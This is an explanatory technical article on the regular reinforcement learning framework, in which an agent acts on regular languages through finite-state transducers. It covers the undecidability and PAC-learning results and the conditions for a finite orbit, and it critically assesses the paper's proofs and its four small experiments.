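# Regular reinforcement learning, the framework of Dohmen, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi

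## What is regular reinforcement learning, and how does it work?

Regular reinforcement learning is a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent acts on whole sets of situations instead of single ones. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error as it acts, observes what happens and collects numerical rewards. In the regular version, the agent observes a regular language, a possibly infinite set of strings described by a small machine called a finite automaton, and every step rewrites the entire set. Taylor Dohmen, Mateo Perez, Fabio Somenzi and Ashutosh Trivedi of the University of Colorado Boulder introduced the framework in *Regular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification. Dohmen's doctoral thesis, *Regular Transformations In Sequential Optimization & Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also covers the framework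 in one chapter.

The motivation for regular reinforcement learning comes from verification, which means proving that a system behaves correctly. Explicit verification tools visit the situations of a system one by one, while symbolic tools manipulate descriptions that each stand for many situations. Dohmen, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi observe that classic reinforcement learning is explicit throughout, and they set out to build the symbolic counterpart. They expect it to help when the number of situations is very large, or when the system already has a compact description, such as a Petri net (a diagram of tokens moving between places).

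### Decision processes and discounted value

A Markov decision process is the standard model of the world an agent acts in. It has a set of states, one of them initial, and a set of actions. For each state and action, it gives a reward and the probability of each possible next state. For example, suppose a machine is either running or broken. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step the machine is running and 0 for each step it is broken. If the agent waits, a running machine breaks down with probability 0.1. If the agent repairs a broken machine, it runs again.

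A policy is a rule for choosing actions, here perhaps "wait while it runs, repair when it breaks". It may depend on the whole history and may involve random choices. Comparing policies requires a single number for each run, usually the discounted sum r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor λ is at least 0 and below 1, so that later rewards count for less. With λ = 0.9, a machine that never broke would have a discounted sum of 10. The discounted value of the process is the best expected discounted sum that policies can achieve.

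### Automata and transducers

A finite automaton consists of finitely many nodes joined by arrows labeled with letters. (Textbooks call the nodes "states", which would be confusing here.) The automaton reads a string letter by letter, following the arrows from a start node, and accepts the string if it ends at an accepting node. In a two-node example from Dohmen's thesis, each 1 moves the automaton to the other node, each 0 leaves it where it is, and only the second node is accepting. This automaton accepts exactly the strings with an odd number of 1s, such as `100` but not `11`. A language is a set of strings, and it is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly its members.

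A star is shorthand for "any number of these, including none", so `tn*` is the infinite language containing `t`, `tn`, `tnn` and so on. Some languages are not regular, such as the set of strings with as many `t`s as `n`s, because an automaton with finitely many nodes cannot keep an unbounded count.

A finite-state transducer is an automaton that also writes output. Dohmen turns the two-node machine into a transducer by having it write `a` for every 0 and `bb` for every 1. It then maps `100` to `bbaa` but gives no output for `11`, because that run ends in a node that does not accept. The relation between strings that a transducer computes is called a rational transduction. Applying a transduction to a language means collecting the outputs for all its strings. If the language is regular, so is the result, which can be computed from the automaton and the transducer without processing individual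 strings. For an automaton with n nodes and a transducer with l nodes, an automaton for the result needs at most n × l nodes. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) repeat this textbook bound in *Computing Inductive Invariants of Regular Abstraction Frameworks* for transducers that write one letter for each letter they read.

### Regular model checking

Regular reinforcement learning takes its combination of languages and transducers from regular model checking, a method for verifying systems of no fixed size. For example, a protocol for sharing a printer should work for any number of computers, and checking each number separately would never end. Regular model checking instead represents each configuration (one concrete situation of the system) as a string with one letter per process. A single automaton can then represent infinitely many configurations, and a transducer updates them all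 at once.

*Regular Model Checking* (Bouajjani, Jonsson and colleagues, CAV 2000) presented the method under that name, though *Regular Model Checking Revisited* (Lin and Rümmer, 2020) finds the basic idea in earlier work by Pnueli and others and by Boigelot and Wolper. The method is still used mainly on systems with arbitrarily many processes. *Regular Model Checking for Systems with Effectively Regular Reachability Relation* (Esparza and Krasotin, 2025) lists mutual exclusion, cache coherence and consensus protocols as examples.

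The standard example is token passing. Each process in a row either has a token (`t`) or does not (`n`). At the start only the leftmost has one, so the initial configurations form `tn*`, with one string for each possible number of processes. At each step the process with the token passes it to the right. In *A Survey of Regular Model Checking*, Abdulla, Jonsson and colleagues give the example of `nntnn` becoming `nnntn`. The transducer copies the leading `n`s, rewrites `tn` as `nt` and copies the rest. Applied repeatedly, starting from the set `tn*`, it yields `ntn*`, then `nntn*`, and so on.

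The property to be proved is often a safety property, meaning that some bad thing never happens. Here the bad configurations are those with at least two tokens, and the strings with at least two `t`s also form a regular language. To prove safety, one computes all reachable configurations and checks that none is bad. From `tn*` the reachable set is `n*tn*`, as Czerner and colleagues note, and every string in it has exactly one token. Computing this set one move at a time would never finish, because each step produces a new language. Much of the research on regular model checking therefore concerns ways to compute the effect of arbitrarily many steps at once.

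Regular reinforcement learning adds to the basic method an agent that makes choices, chance that affects the outcome, and a reward for the agent to maximise. Esparza and Krasotin study an extension of the basic method to randomised systems, but it also has no maximising agent. They check whether a goal is reached with probability 1 against every scheduler in some class.

### Why regular languages?

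Dohmen and colleagues mention natural language as another way to describe sets of situations, but they prefer regular languages, partly because these are unambiguous. An automaton specifies exactly which configurations are in a set, and a transducer specifies exactly how they change.

They also point to the useful theoretical properties of regular languages. Many different automata can accept the same language, but every regular language has a smallest deterministic automaton (one with no choice of arrow). Legay and Wolper (2008), in *On (Omega-)Regular Model Checking*, recall that this minimal form is unique up to the naming of its nodes. An agent needs something like this because it may reach the same language by two routes and receive automata that look different. Minimising both reveals that it is in the same state. Algorithms can also decide whether a regular language is empty and whether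 one contains another, which makes it possible to compute rewards that depend on such questions.

The remaining reason is that regular languages are easy to learn, in the sense that efficient algorithms can infer an automaton from examples or queries. This matters less in the 2024 framework because the environment provides the automata, so the agent doesn't have to infer them.

### The regular MDP

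The framework's central formal object is the regular Markov decision process, or regular MDP. It has six parts, and the right-hand column below gives each one for the version of token passing worked through next.

| Part | What it is | In token passing |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | the letters that make up configurations | `t` and `n` |
| Initial language | the regular language in which a run starts | `tn*` |
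| Transductions | a finite set of rational transductions | two, T_a and T_b |
| Actions | a finite set of choices for the agent | a, b and c |
| Transition probabilities | for each language and action, a distribution over the transductions | a always gives T_a, b always gives T_b, c gives T_a with probability p and T_b otherwise |
| Reward | a function from languages to numbers within fixed bounds | 0 if every string in the language has exactly one token, −1 otherwise |

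At each step, the agent observes the current language L, never an individual configuration within it, and picks an action. The environment draws a transduction θ from the distribution for L and that action, applies it to every string in L at once, and returns the new language θ(L) and the reward for L. The next step starts from θ(L).

Probability plays a different role from the nondeterminism inside a transducer. If a transducer allows two outputs for the same string, both go into the next language and the agent has to account for both. When an action instead leads to two transductions with probability one half each, the environment draws one, and the agent sees only the language that transduction produces.

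Regular reinforcement learning still uses an ordinary Markov decision process. Its states are the languages reachable from the initial one by applying the transductions in any order, and this set of languages is called the orbit. The orbit is at most countable, because each language in it comes from a finite sequence of transductions drawn from a finite set. It may well be infinite, though, which makes exact computation impossible in general and rules out the simplest learning algorithms except under special conditions.

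### Token passing as a decision problem

Nothing can go wrong in the original protocol, so an agent has nothing to learn. Dohmen and colleagues therefore add a way to fail. The processes are numbered from left to right, starting at 0. Under action a, an even-numbered holder passes its token on, while an odd-numbered holder keeps its token and passes on a copy. Action b does the reverse. Action c chooses randomly between the effects of a and b.

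Going by the arrows in Dohmen's thesis, the transducer for `a` needs four nodes. It alternates between two of them while copying the leading `n`s, to track whether the current position is even or odd. When it reads the `t`, it writes `n` at an even position and `t` at an odd one. The third node turns the next `n` into a `t`, and the fourth copies whatever is left.

With three processes, the starting string is `tnn`. The token is at position 0, so T_a writes `ntn`, which moves the token one position to the right. T_b treats even positions the other way and writes `ttn`, which has two tokens. The same happens for any number of processes from two upwards, so a turns `tn*` into `ntn*` and b turns it into `ttn*`. The one-process row `t` drops out because its process has no neighbour to pass the token to. The reward is 0 for `ntn*`, where every string has exactly one token, and −1 for `ttn*`, where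 every string has two.

At `ntn*` the token is at position 1, which is odd, so the right action is b. The optimal policy alternates a, b, a, b forever, following the parity of the token's position, and collects 0 at every step. Action c is never better; from `tn*`, it produces a second token with probability 1 − p. Each language along the optimal path has one more leading `n` than the last, so even this toy problem has infinitely many states.

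In the worked example, the agent is penalized on arrival, so b gives a reward of −1 immediately. In the formal definition, the reward depends on the language the agent is leaving, which delays every penalty by one step but does not affect which policy is best.

The other problem comes from an assumption, stated in a footnote, that the transducers' input has at most one token. Dohmen and colleagues justify this on the grounds that nothing ever removes a token and, in their view, there is nothing left to learn once a second one appears. Bouajjani and colleagues made much the same assumption in 2000, but their system could not violate it, whereas a wrong action violates it here. Neither transducer can read a second `t`, so `ttn*` has no outputs and the next state is the empty language. Read literally, the example then gives a reward of 0 again, because the empty language has no string that breaks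 the rule. The agent is therefore penalized only once for its mistake. That is still worse than not making it, so the optimal policy is unchanged, but anyone implementing the example would do better to end the episode at the first failure.

The reward encodes the safety property "exactly one token" for all sizes together, so a single bad string among infinitely many good ones makes the reward −1. Since no reward is ever above 0, a policy with an expected discounted sum of 0 never produces a row, of any length, with more than one token. The definition does not require rewards to encode safety, however. Any bounded function of the language will do, such as a score for how much of a target set the language covers. The regular languages describe the state of the system, not what the agent should achieve. In reward machines, by contrast, an automaton reads the history and determines the rewards.

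### Where the generalisation comes from

A neural network in ordinary reinforcement learning generalises by estimating what will work in a new situation from what worked in similar ones. Dohmen and colleagues contrast this with their own setting, in which the environment supplies the generalisation. When the agent plays `a` at `tn*` and receives `ntn*`, it learns what the action does whether there are two processes or two million, without having to estimate it from similar cases.

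This advantage holds only within a single language. The agent has to discover for itself that `tn*` and `nntn*` call for the same action, and with infinitely many languages it will still need some way of guessing.

Acting on sets also limits the agent, because it must apply the same action to every configuration in the current language. This doesn't matter in token passing, where all the strings in a state have the token at the same position. But if the run started from `n*tn*`, with the token anywhere, action a would duplicate the token in the rows where it sits at an odd position, and b would duplicate it in the others. No policy could then avoid the penalty, although avoiding it would be easy for any single row.

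## What can be computed or learned in a regular MDP?

The usual way to solve a Markov decision process is to list its states and compute a value for each, which is impossible when the orbit is infinite. Dohmen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute optimal values exactly for every regular MDP, but that algorithms can approximate discounted values and agents can learn near-optimal policies from experience. They also give three conditions meant to make the problem finite, so that ordinary table-based learning applies. The main results hold, but some statements are broader than their proofs support, and one of the three conditions needs an extra assumption.

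### Why exact values are out of reach

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine applies the rule for its current internal mode (called a "state" in textbooks) and the symbol under the head. It then writes a symbol, changes its mode and moves the head one cell. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will eventually halt.

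Dohmen and colleagues show that a transducer can carry out one step of any such machine. They write the tape as a string of 0s and 1s and insert a letter for the mode just after the cell under the head. Suppose the machine is in mode q and reads a 1, and its rule is to write 0, move right and switch to mode r. Then `01q10` becomes `001r0`. Each step changes only a few neighbouring letters, so the transducer needs only finitely many nodes, and applying it repeatedly runs the machine.

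They conclude from this construction and Rice's theorem, a classic result about programs, that no algorithm can decide any fixed non-trivial property of regular MDPs, meaning one that some regular MDPs have and others lack. Taken literally, this is false, because having exactly three actions is a non-trivial property that anyone can check by counting. Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, not how it is written.

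A direct argument avoids the problem. It uses a regular MDP with one action and one transduction, which performs a step of the machine. The MDP starts from a single string that describes a blank tape. The reward is −1 if the language contains a halted configuration and 0 otherwise. The transducer gives no output for halted configurations, so the penalty comes only once. The discounted value is therefore −λᵏ if the machine halts after k steps and 0 if it never halts. For any λ above 0, an algorithm that decides whether the value is at least 0 would also decide whether the machine halts, which is impossible.

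This example has no chance, no choice and no infinite language in it. The difficulty comes entirely from repeating a transduction, as it does in regular model checking. (With λ = 0 the value is just the reward of the initial language, so the corollary that the value problem is undecidable "under any objective" is also slightly too broad.)

### Approximating the value

Theorem 2 concerns computable regular MDPs, meaning those for which an algorithm can compute the rewards and the transition probabilities. The optimal discounted value D(L) from a language L satisfies the Bellman equation, the basic equation of sequential decision-making:

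D(L) = maxₐ { r(L) + λ Σ_θ p(θ | L, a) · D(θ(L)) }

In words, the value of L is its reward plus λ times the expected value of the next language, under the best action. The equation refers to infinitely many languages, so we can't solve it by listing them, but we can truncate it by setting D₀ = 0 for every language and computing Dₙ from Dₙ₋₁ with the same formula. Then Dₙ(L) is the best expected discounted sum over n rewards, and computing it takes only finitely many applications of the transducers.

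If no reward exceeds b in absolute value, the neglected rewards add up to at most bλⁿ + bλⁿ⁺¹ + … = bλⁿ/(1 − λ), which is below any given tolerance ε when n is large enough. (The paper and Dohmen's thesis both print λⁿ⁺¹ in this bound, but Dₙ includes n rewards, so the first neglected one has weight λⁿ. Correcting the exponent raises the required n by one.) With b = 1 and ε = 0.1, 44 steps are enough for λ = 0.9 and 688 for λ = 0.99.

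The halting example shows how one can approximate a number to any accuracy without being able to decide whether it is 0. With λ = 0.9, a machine that halts at step 100 has a value of about −0.00003, and one that never halts has a value of 0. A tolerance of 0.1 doesn't separate them. A finer tolerance would, but it could still fail to separate a machine that halts at step 1,000 from one that never halts, and no algorithm can determine in advance how fine the tolerance must be for a given machine.

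This limits the theorem's use for verification. In token passing, safety corresponds to a value of exactly 0, but a failure that is certain to occur at step 22 also gives a value within 0.1 of 0, since 0.9²² is just under 0.1. The theorem also requires discounting. Without it, the total reward in the halting example is either −1 or 0, so approximating it to within 0.4 would solve the halting problem.

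### Learning from samples

The algorithms discussed so far are given the model, but a learning agent is not. The usual guarantee for such an agent is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) defines this as outputting, after a specified number of episodes, a policy whose value is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. Definitions differ on whether the number of samples must be polynomial, which matters a lot for regular MDPs. Dohmen and colleagues require it, but *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) deliberately requires only a finite bound that depends on quantities available to the learner.

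Discounted values are PAC-learnable for every regular MDP (Theorem 3). The proof uses the same cut-off. It applies each transduction to the initial language, then to each resulting language, and so on for n steps. This "unfolding" is an ordinary finite MDP, so an existing PAC algorithm can be applied to it.

After step n, the best policy might collect b at every step while the learned policy collects −b, so ignoring those steps can add an error of twice the neglected tail. The proof allows a tail of ε and a learning error of ε/2, which guarantees only a total error of at most 2.5ε. Shrinking the tail to ε/4 reduces this bound to ε but requires a longer horizon. The table gives the figures for two transductions, rewards between −1 and 1, and an error of 0.1.

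| | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed to approximate the value | 44 | 688 |
| Most languages in an unfolding of that length | 2⁴⁴ − 1, about 18 trillion | 2⁶⁸⁸ − 1, about 10²⁰⁷ |
| Steps needed to guarantee the learned policy | 57 | 826 |
| Extra steps each time the error is halved | about 7 | about 69 |

Learning takes more episodes as the number of languages grows. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* that, for a finite process with S states, A actions and H steps, the best possible guarantee of learning a policy within ε of optimal requires about S·A·H³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Even with the shorter horizon of 44 steps, two actions and 18 trillion languages as states, this bound exceeds 10²⁰ episodes.

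These are worst cases, and a particular problem may be far smaller. In token passing, most sequences of transductions lead to the same few languages. After any number of steps, there is one language with a single token, one in which a second token has just appeared, and the empty language that follows a failure. The 44-step unfolding therefore contains 88 distinct languages rather than 18 trillion.

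The worst-case complexity is polynomial in 1/ε if λ is fixed, and Theorem 3 is correct in that sense, but the degree of the polynomial grows as λ approaches 1. With |Θ| transductions, the number of languages grows roughly as 1/ε to the power log|Θ|/log(1/λ). For two transductions, that exponent is about 6.6 when λ = 0.9 and about 69 when λ = 0.99. In the finite processes that Zhang and colleagues study, by contrast, the complexity is polynomial in the horizon as well.

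No algorithm can avoid this growth, as this guessing game shows. Let the start language contain only the string `#`, and let the two actions insert a 0 or a 1 just before the `#`. After 43 steps, the agent has spelled one of 2⁴³ possible words. One of these words is secret, and the reward is 1 whenever the current string begins with it and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.9, spelling the secret word yields a total discounted reward of about 0.108, so a policy that misses it is more than 0.1 from optimal. A wrong guess yields no reward and rules out only the word guessed. If the secret word is picked at random, a learner must try about nine tenths of the words, or about 8 trillion, to find it with probability 0.9.

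This restates, in terms of strings, a lower bound from Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*. They use a binary tree of depth H with a reward at one random leaf, and prove that a near-optimal planner needs on the order of 2ᴴ calls to a simulator. Their planner may query the simulator at any state, whereas an ordinary learner has to reach that state first. They also give a planning algorithm whose running time at each state doesn't depend on the number of states, which is useful when there are infinitely many, but still grows exponentially with the horizon.

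Dohmen's thesis restricts Theorem 3 to computable regular MDPs and adds a corollary without a separate proof. If an algorithm can compute the rewards and transition probabilities in polynomial time, then discounted values are "efficiently" PAC-learnable, meaning that the learner also runs in polynomial time. The secret-word game meets this condition because checking whether a string begins with a given word takes almost no time. The corollary too can therefore only hold for fixed λ. A full proof would also have to control the size of the automata, because each transduction can multiply the number of nodes.

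### Conditions for a finite orbit

Computing and learning are much easier if the orbit is finite, because each language in it has its own row in a table, labelled by the language's minimal automaton. Dohmen and colleagues give two conditions that guarantee a finite orbit.

Proposition 1 assumes that the initial language is finite and that no transduction lengthens a string. If the alphabet has k letters and the longest initial string has length m, every later string is at most m letters long. There are N = 1 + k + … + kᵐ such strings, and each language in the orbit is a set of these strings, so the orbit is finite, with at most 2ᴺ languages. This bound is usually very loose. For token passing with exactly three processes, it allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 languages, but the orbit has only six: `tnn`, `ntn`, `nnt`, `ttn`, `ntt` and the empty language.

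Proposition 1 requires a finite starting language. Token passing from `tn*` also has transductions that preserve length, but its orbit is infinite. An infinite starting language can also bring back undecidability. Suppose a Turing machine starts on blank tapes of every length at once, and a string drops out when the machine runs off the end of its tape. If the machine halts, it does so on every tape that is long enough, so the halting problem arises again even though the transducer never changes the length of a string. Proposition 1 therefore covers only systems of a fixed size, which have the least need for regular languages.

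Proposition 2 states that if every transduction is "specializing", meaning that θ(L) is always a subset of L, then an initial language with n strings has an orbit of at most 2ⁿ languages. This assumption is much stronger than it looks, because a specializing transduction can never rewrite a string. When the language has a single string x, the output can only be x or nothing, so the transduction can only keep some strings and drop the rest.

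The order of filters doesn't matter, and applying one twice has no further effect, so the current language depends only on the initial language and which filters the environment has used so far. The orbit therefore has at most 2^|Θ| languages, even if the initial language is infinite. With three filters, it has at most eight. This improves the bound, but the condition is narrow because it can describe an agent that rules out possibilities but not a system in which anything moves.

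### Merging languages that behave alike

The remaining condition allows an infinite orbit but groups its languages into classes. Two languages are equivalent if they have the same reward and applying any sequence of transductions to both always gives languages with equal rewards. If there are only finitely many classes, a table with one row per class might be enough.

Dohmen and colleagues find two classes in token passing, one for an even number of `n`s before the token and one for an odd number. Read strictly, the definition gives four classes, because languages with a second token form one more and the empty language forms another. Two classes are enough if the episode ends at the first failure.

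Proposition 3, which says that there are finitely many classes whenever the reward depends only on strings up to some fixed length n, is not true in general. A counterexample uses the strings `x`, `xx`, `xxx` and so on, with one transduction ("push") that adds an `x` and another ("pop") that removes one. The initial language contains only `x`. The reward is 1 if the current language contains the empty string and 0 otherwise, so it depends only on strings of length 0. Two pops turn `xx` into the empty string, with reward 1, but turn `xxxxx` into `xxx`, with reward 0, so the languages containing only `xx` and only `xxxxx` are in different classes. The same method separates any two different lengths, so there are infinitely many classes.

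The proposition fails because pop can bring information from long strings into the range that determines the reward. It becomes true if no transduction shortens a string. A string longer than n then stays longer than n, so the short strings in the next language depend only on the short strings in the current one. By induction, all future rewards also depend only on the current short strings. There are finitely many sets of short strings, so there are finitely many classes. With two letters and n = 3, there are at most 32,768.

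The definition also leaves out the transition probabilities, which in a regular MDP may depend on the current language. Suppose the environment swaps the effects of actions a and b in token passing once the token reaches position 10. The transductions and rewards don't change, so `tn*` and the language with ten leading `n`s still fall into the same class. But the right action is a in `tn*` and b in the other language, and a table with one row for both cannot represent this difference.

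*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) uses a stricter notion, in which states in the same block must have the same probability of moving to each block under each action. For regular MDPs, it is enough to also require that each action have the same distribution over transductions in equivalent languages. The repaired Proposition 3 then requires these distributions, like the reward, to depend only on the short strings. In the original token passing, they don't depend on the language, so the merging there is sound.

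### Q-learning on classes

With finitely many classes, Dohmen and colleagues propose Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps one number Q(C, a) for each class C and action a. The number estimates the discounted sum that the agent will collect if it takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. Suppose it takes a in class C, receives reward r and lands in class C′. It then updates the entry:

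Q(C, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(C, a) + α · (r + λ · maxₐ′ Q(C′, a′))

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must also have an infinite sum, so that the entry can reach the correct value from any starting value, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of noise shrinks to zero. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions.

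Both the paper and the thesis print this update without the factor λ, which can't be right for discounted values. Suppose there is a single class with one action and a reward of 1 at every step. The printed rule then adds α to the entry each time, and since the learning rates have an infinite sum, the entry grows without limit. With the factor restored and λ = 0.9, the entry converges to 10, the correct value. Watkins and Dayan allow an undiscounted version, but only for processes that are sure to end in an absorbing goal state.

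Dean and Givan give an algorithm that finds the classes by merging states when the orbit is finite, but no general method exists for infinite orbits. In the halting example, the language that contains the machine's starting configuration is equivalent to the empty language exactly when the machine never halts, so an algorithm that could always recognise equivalent languages would solve the halting problem. In token passing, a person can identify the even and odd classes from the protocol. When nobody can identify the classes, Dohmen and colleagues replace the table with a neural network that takes the automaton itself as input, and the convergence guarantee no longer applies.

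## How does the neural version work, and what did the experiments show?

A neural network replaces the table. It takes the automaton for the current language as input, in the form of a graph, and chooses the next action. Dohmen and colleagues call this deep regular reinforcement learning and tested it on four small problems. The agent made progress on all four, but the experiments give little evidence that it can handle automata unlike those it trained on.

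### From automaton to action

An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs, while automata come in all sizes. A graph neural network gives every node its own vector (a list of numbers) and updates all the vectors by the same rule, so the number of nodes doesn't matter. The network in regular reinforcement learning works as follows:

1. Each node starts with two bits. The first is 1 for the start node, and the second is 1 for accepting nodes. The smallest automaton for `tn*` has two nodes, which get (1, 0) and (0, 1).
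2. For each letter, the network performs a separate graph convolution, an operation that Kipf and Welling proposed, using only the arrows with that letter. It takes a weighted sum of the vectors of a node and its neighbours and multiplies the result by a matrix of learned numbers.
3. For each node, the network averages the results over all letters. It then applies a function called LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones.
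4. Steps 2 and 3 make up one layer. There are three layers, and their vectors have 256 numbers.
5. The network adds up the vectors of all nodes. It also takes the largest value in each of the 256 positions, and joins the two results into one list of 512 numbers.
6. Two small ordinary networks, or heads, read this list. The policy head gives a probability for each action, and the value head estimates the discounted sum of future rewards.

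The network learns matrices for letters rather than nodes, so it can process automata of any size over the same alphabet. But each layer carries information only one arrow further, so after three layers a node's vector reflects only the part of the automaton within three arrows of it.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, trains the whole network. It makes an action more likely if the action turned out better than the value head predicted, and it limits how far each update can change the policy. All four experiments use a discount factor of 0.99, and each learning curve is the average of five training runs.

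### Token passing

In this experiment, the agent receives 1 for every step that leaves exactly one token and −1 for a failure. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, so a perfect run scores 30. If the episode ends at the first failure, an agent that chooses between actions a and b by coin toss scores about 0 on average.

Dohmen and colleagues compared two kinds of input. The first was the automaton for the current language, such as `nntn*`. The second was one of two automata, one for an even number of `n`s before the token and one for an odd number. Over about 50,000 training steps, the agent learned faster with the second kind.

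The raw automata are harder because the heads have to work out from a sum of node vectors whether the number of leading `n`s is even or odd. Each extra `n` adds a node to a chain. Nodes in the middle of a long chain have identical surroundings, so they get identical vectors, and each new one adds the same amount to the sum.

No choice of weights can get this right for every chain length, assuming the automata have no dead-end node for rejected strings, as in Dohmen's drawings. The heads are piecewise linear functions with finitely many pieces, so once the chain is long enough, each extra `n` changes each action's score by a fixed amount. From some point on, the same action always has the highest score (or ties for it), while the correct action keeps alternating. This failure doesn't show up within the 30-step limit.

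The parity automata avoid it because the network receives only two different inputs. But the experimenters supplied most of the solution by telling the agent that parity matters, so it only had to learn which action goes with which input.

### Duplicating pebbles

A pebble starts in the top left corner of a 4 × 4 grid. At each move, the agent picks two adjacent directions, such as down and right, and every pebble splits into two copies, one for each direction. Pebbles that leave the grid reappear on the opposite side. The agent gets 1 if some pebble reaches the goal and −1 if any pebble visits too many traps. (The stated rule is that a pebble's cost, 1 per trap visit, must not exceed 2. But Dohmen and colleagues also describe a second visit as a failure, so the real limit seems to be one.)

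The configurations here are paths, written as strings of directions. Each move adds one node and two arrows leading to it to the automaton, and doubles the number of paths. After 20 moves, an automaton with 21 nodes would represent more than a million paths. The environment computes the reward by solving a linear program to find the path with the highest cost.

The agent learned the optimal policy in about 10,000 training steps. The policy is to move "down, right" twice and then "up, left" twice, which produces 16 pebbles on four cells. A third "down, right" would take two of the pebbles into a trap again, so the agent turns back and uses the wrap-around instead.

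The compression is real, but the problem is tiny, with four pairs of directions and so only 256 sequences of four moves. Trying them all would take about 1,000 steps, a tenth of what the agent needed.

### The shunting yard algorithm

People usually write arithmetic with operators between the numbers, as in `7-1*3`. Postfix notation puts each operator after its operands, so the same expression becomes `713*-`, and it needs no brackets. Dijkstra's shunting yard algorithm converts the usual notation into postfix using a stack, a pile from which you can remove only the top item.

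Each state in this experiment is a string consisting of the remaining input, the stack and the output, separated by `#`. The agent can move the next input character to the output, push it onto the stack, or pop the top of the stack to the output. It receives a reward of 1 if the final expression has the right value, 0.5 if it is valid but has the wrong value, and −1 if it is invalid.

One of Dohmen's example runs starts from `7-1*3##`. After three actions the state is `*3#-#71`, and the agent must either push `*` or pop `-`. The trained agent pushes `*`, moves the 3 and pops both operators, which gives `713*-`, or 7 − (1 × 3) = 4. Popping `-` instead of pushing `*` would have led to `71-3*`, or (7 − 1) × 3 = 18, which earns only 0.5.

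Dohmen and colleagues report that the agent learned "an effective strategy" in about 100,000 steps, and show three successful runs. They don't give a success rate, and readers can't work one out from the average reward alone. An average of 0.75 could mean that half the answers are right and the rest merely valid, or that 87.5% are right and the rest invalid.

### Modified tangrams

A tangram is a puzzle in which the player covers a silhouette with flat tiles. This version has six tiles in a unit square and a target shaped like ×. To turn shapes into languages, Dohmen and colleagues write the coordinates of each point in binary and read the two expansions side by side, so each letter is a pair of bits. The first pair picks a quarter of the square, the second picks a quarter of that quarter, and so on. The strings that begin with (1, 0), for example, make up the lower right quarter. An automaton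 can also describe a diagonal edge, because the first position where the two expansions differ determines which coordinate is larger.

Transducers then move the tiles. Shifting a tile right by half the width of the square flips the first x-bit of every string, and reflecting it about the line y = ½ flips every y-bit. The agent moves one tile at a time and plays "submit" to go on to the next. It then receives a reward proportional to how much of the still uncovered target the tile covers. Every other action incurs a penalty of 0.01.

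The network receives all six tiles as one nondeterministic automaton, with special letters marking the active tile. Dohmen's thesis shows the result as a learning curve over about 50,000 steps, with pictures of the agent's arrangement at four points in one arbitrarily chosen run. Neither the thesis nor the paper reports how often the agent solves the puzzle.

### How strong is the evidence?

| Experiment | Strings in each state | Starting state | Reported result |
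|---|---|---|---|
| Token passing | infinitely many | always `tn*` | faster learning with parity automata |
| Duplicating pebbles | 1 to 16 on the optimal route | always the same | optimal policy after about 10,000 steps |
| Shunting yard | one | random expression | effective strategy after about 100,000 steps |
| Modified tangrams | infinitely many | always the same | pictures of progress over about 50,000 steps |

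In three of the four experiments, a fixed list of actions would solve the task. Token passing needs a, b, a, b and so on, the pebbles need four particular moves, and the tangram needs one sequence of shifts, reflections and submissions. The network does not receive the step number as input, so it has to distinguish the automata along the route, but it never has to solve a new problem.

The framework is meant for acting on sets of strings, but none of the experiments combines varied starting states with languages of more than one string. Only the shunting yard varies the starting state, and each language there contains a single string, so the agent is doing ordinary reinforcement learning on strings.

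The only comparison is on token passing, and both sides use automata, so we can't tell whether symbolic states helped. A fair baseline for token passing would give an ordinary network the token's position as a number. For the pebbles, 16 numbers would be enough, because the future depends only on which cells hold pebbles and the highest cost of any pebble in each cell.

The experiments also lack a test on instances larger than those used in training. One could train the agent on the first 30 positions of the token and test it on the next 30, or train it on short expressions and test it on long ones. Researchers in automated planning already pursue this kind of generalisation. According to *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026), graph networks have become a standard choice for learning one policy for all instances of a planning problem, because they can handle inputs that grow with the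 instance.

### One language, many automata

The network takes as input an automaton, not the language it accepts. Unrolling the loop in the automaton for `tn*` adds a third node without changing which strings the automaton accepts. This changes the sum over nodes, so the network may choose a different action even though the language, and therefore the state, is the same.

Minimising every automaton first would solve this for deterministic automata, but Dohmen and colleagues don't mention this step when they describe the network. They use a nondeterministic automaton for the tangrams, and a language can have several different smallest nondeterministic automata.

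The network can also make the opposite error and treat different languages as the same. For example, a string might have one 1 and one 2, with ten 0s before them, ten between them and ten after them. Swapping the 1 and the 2 gives a different language, but three layers are too few for any node's vector to reflect both digits. The sum and maximum of the vectors are therefore the same for both strings, so the network must treat them alike.

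### Later encoders

Several later projects also turn automata into vectors, but their automata describe the task, while the agent observes the environment separately. Their results don't apply directly to regular reinforcement learning, though they suggest improvements and better tests.

One improvement is to reverse the arrows before applying Kipf and Welling's convolution, as *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) does for reward machines. Each node's vector then reflects the nodes reachable from it, which makes sense because what an automaton will accept depends on the states it can still reach. Dohmen and colleagues don't specify a direction.

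Another option is to train the encoder separately. In *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) first trained an encoder in a dummy environment containing only the task automata. They then froze it and trained a policy in Letterworld, a 7 × 7 grid where the agent must visit some letters and avoid others. Over ten runs, policies with the frozen encoder completed more than 95% of tasks on average, while those without pretraining barely learned. The encoder had trained on combinations of at most five automata, but it handled combinations of ten almost perfectly.

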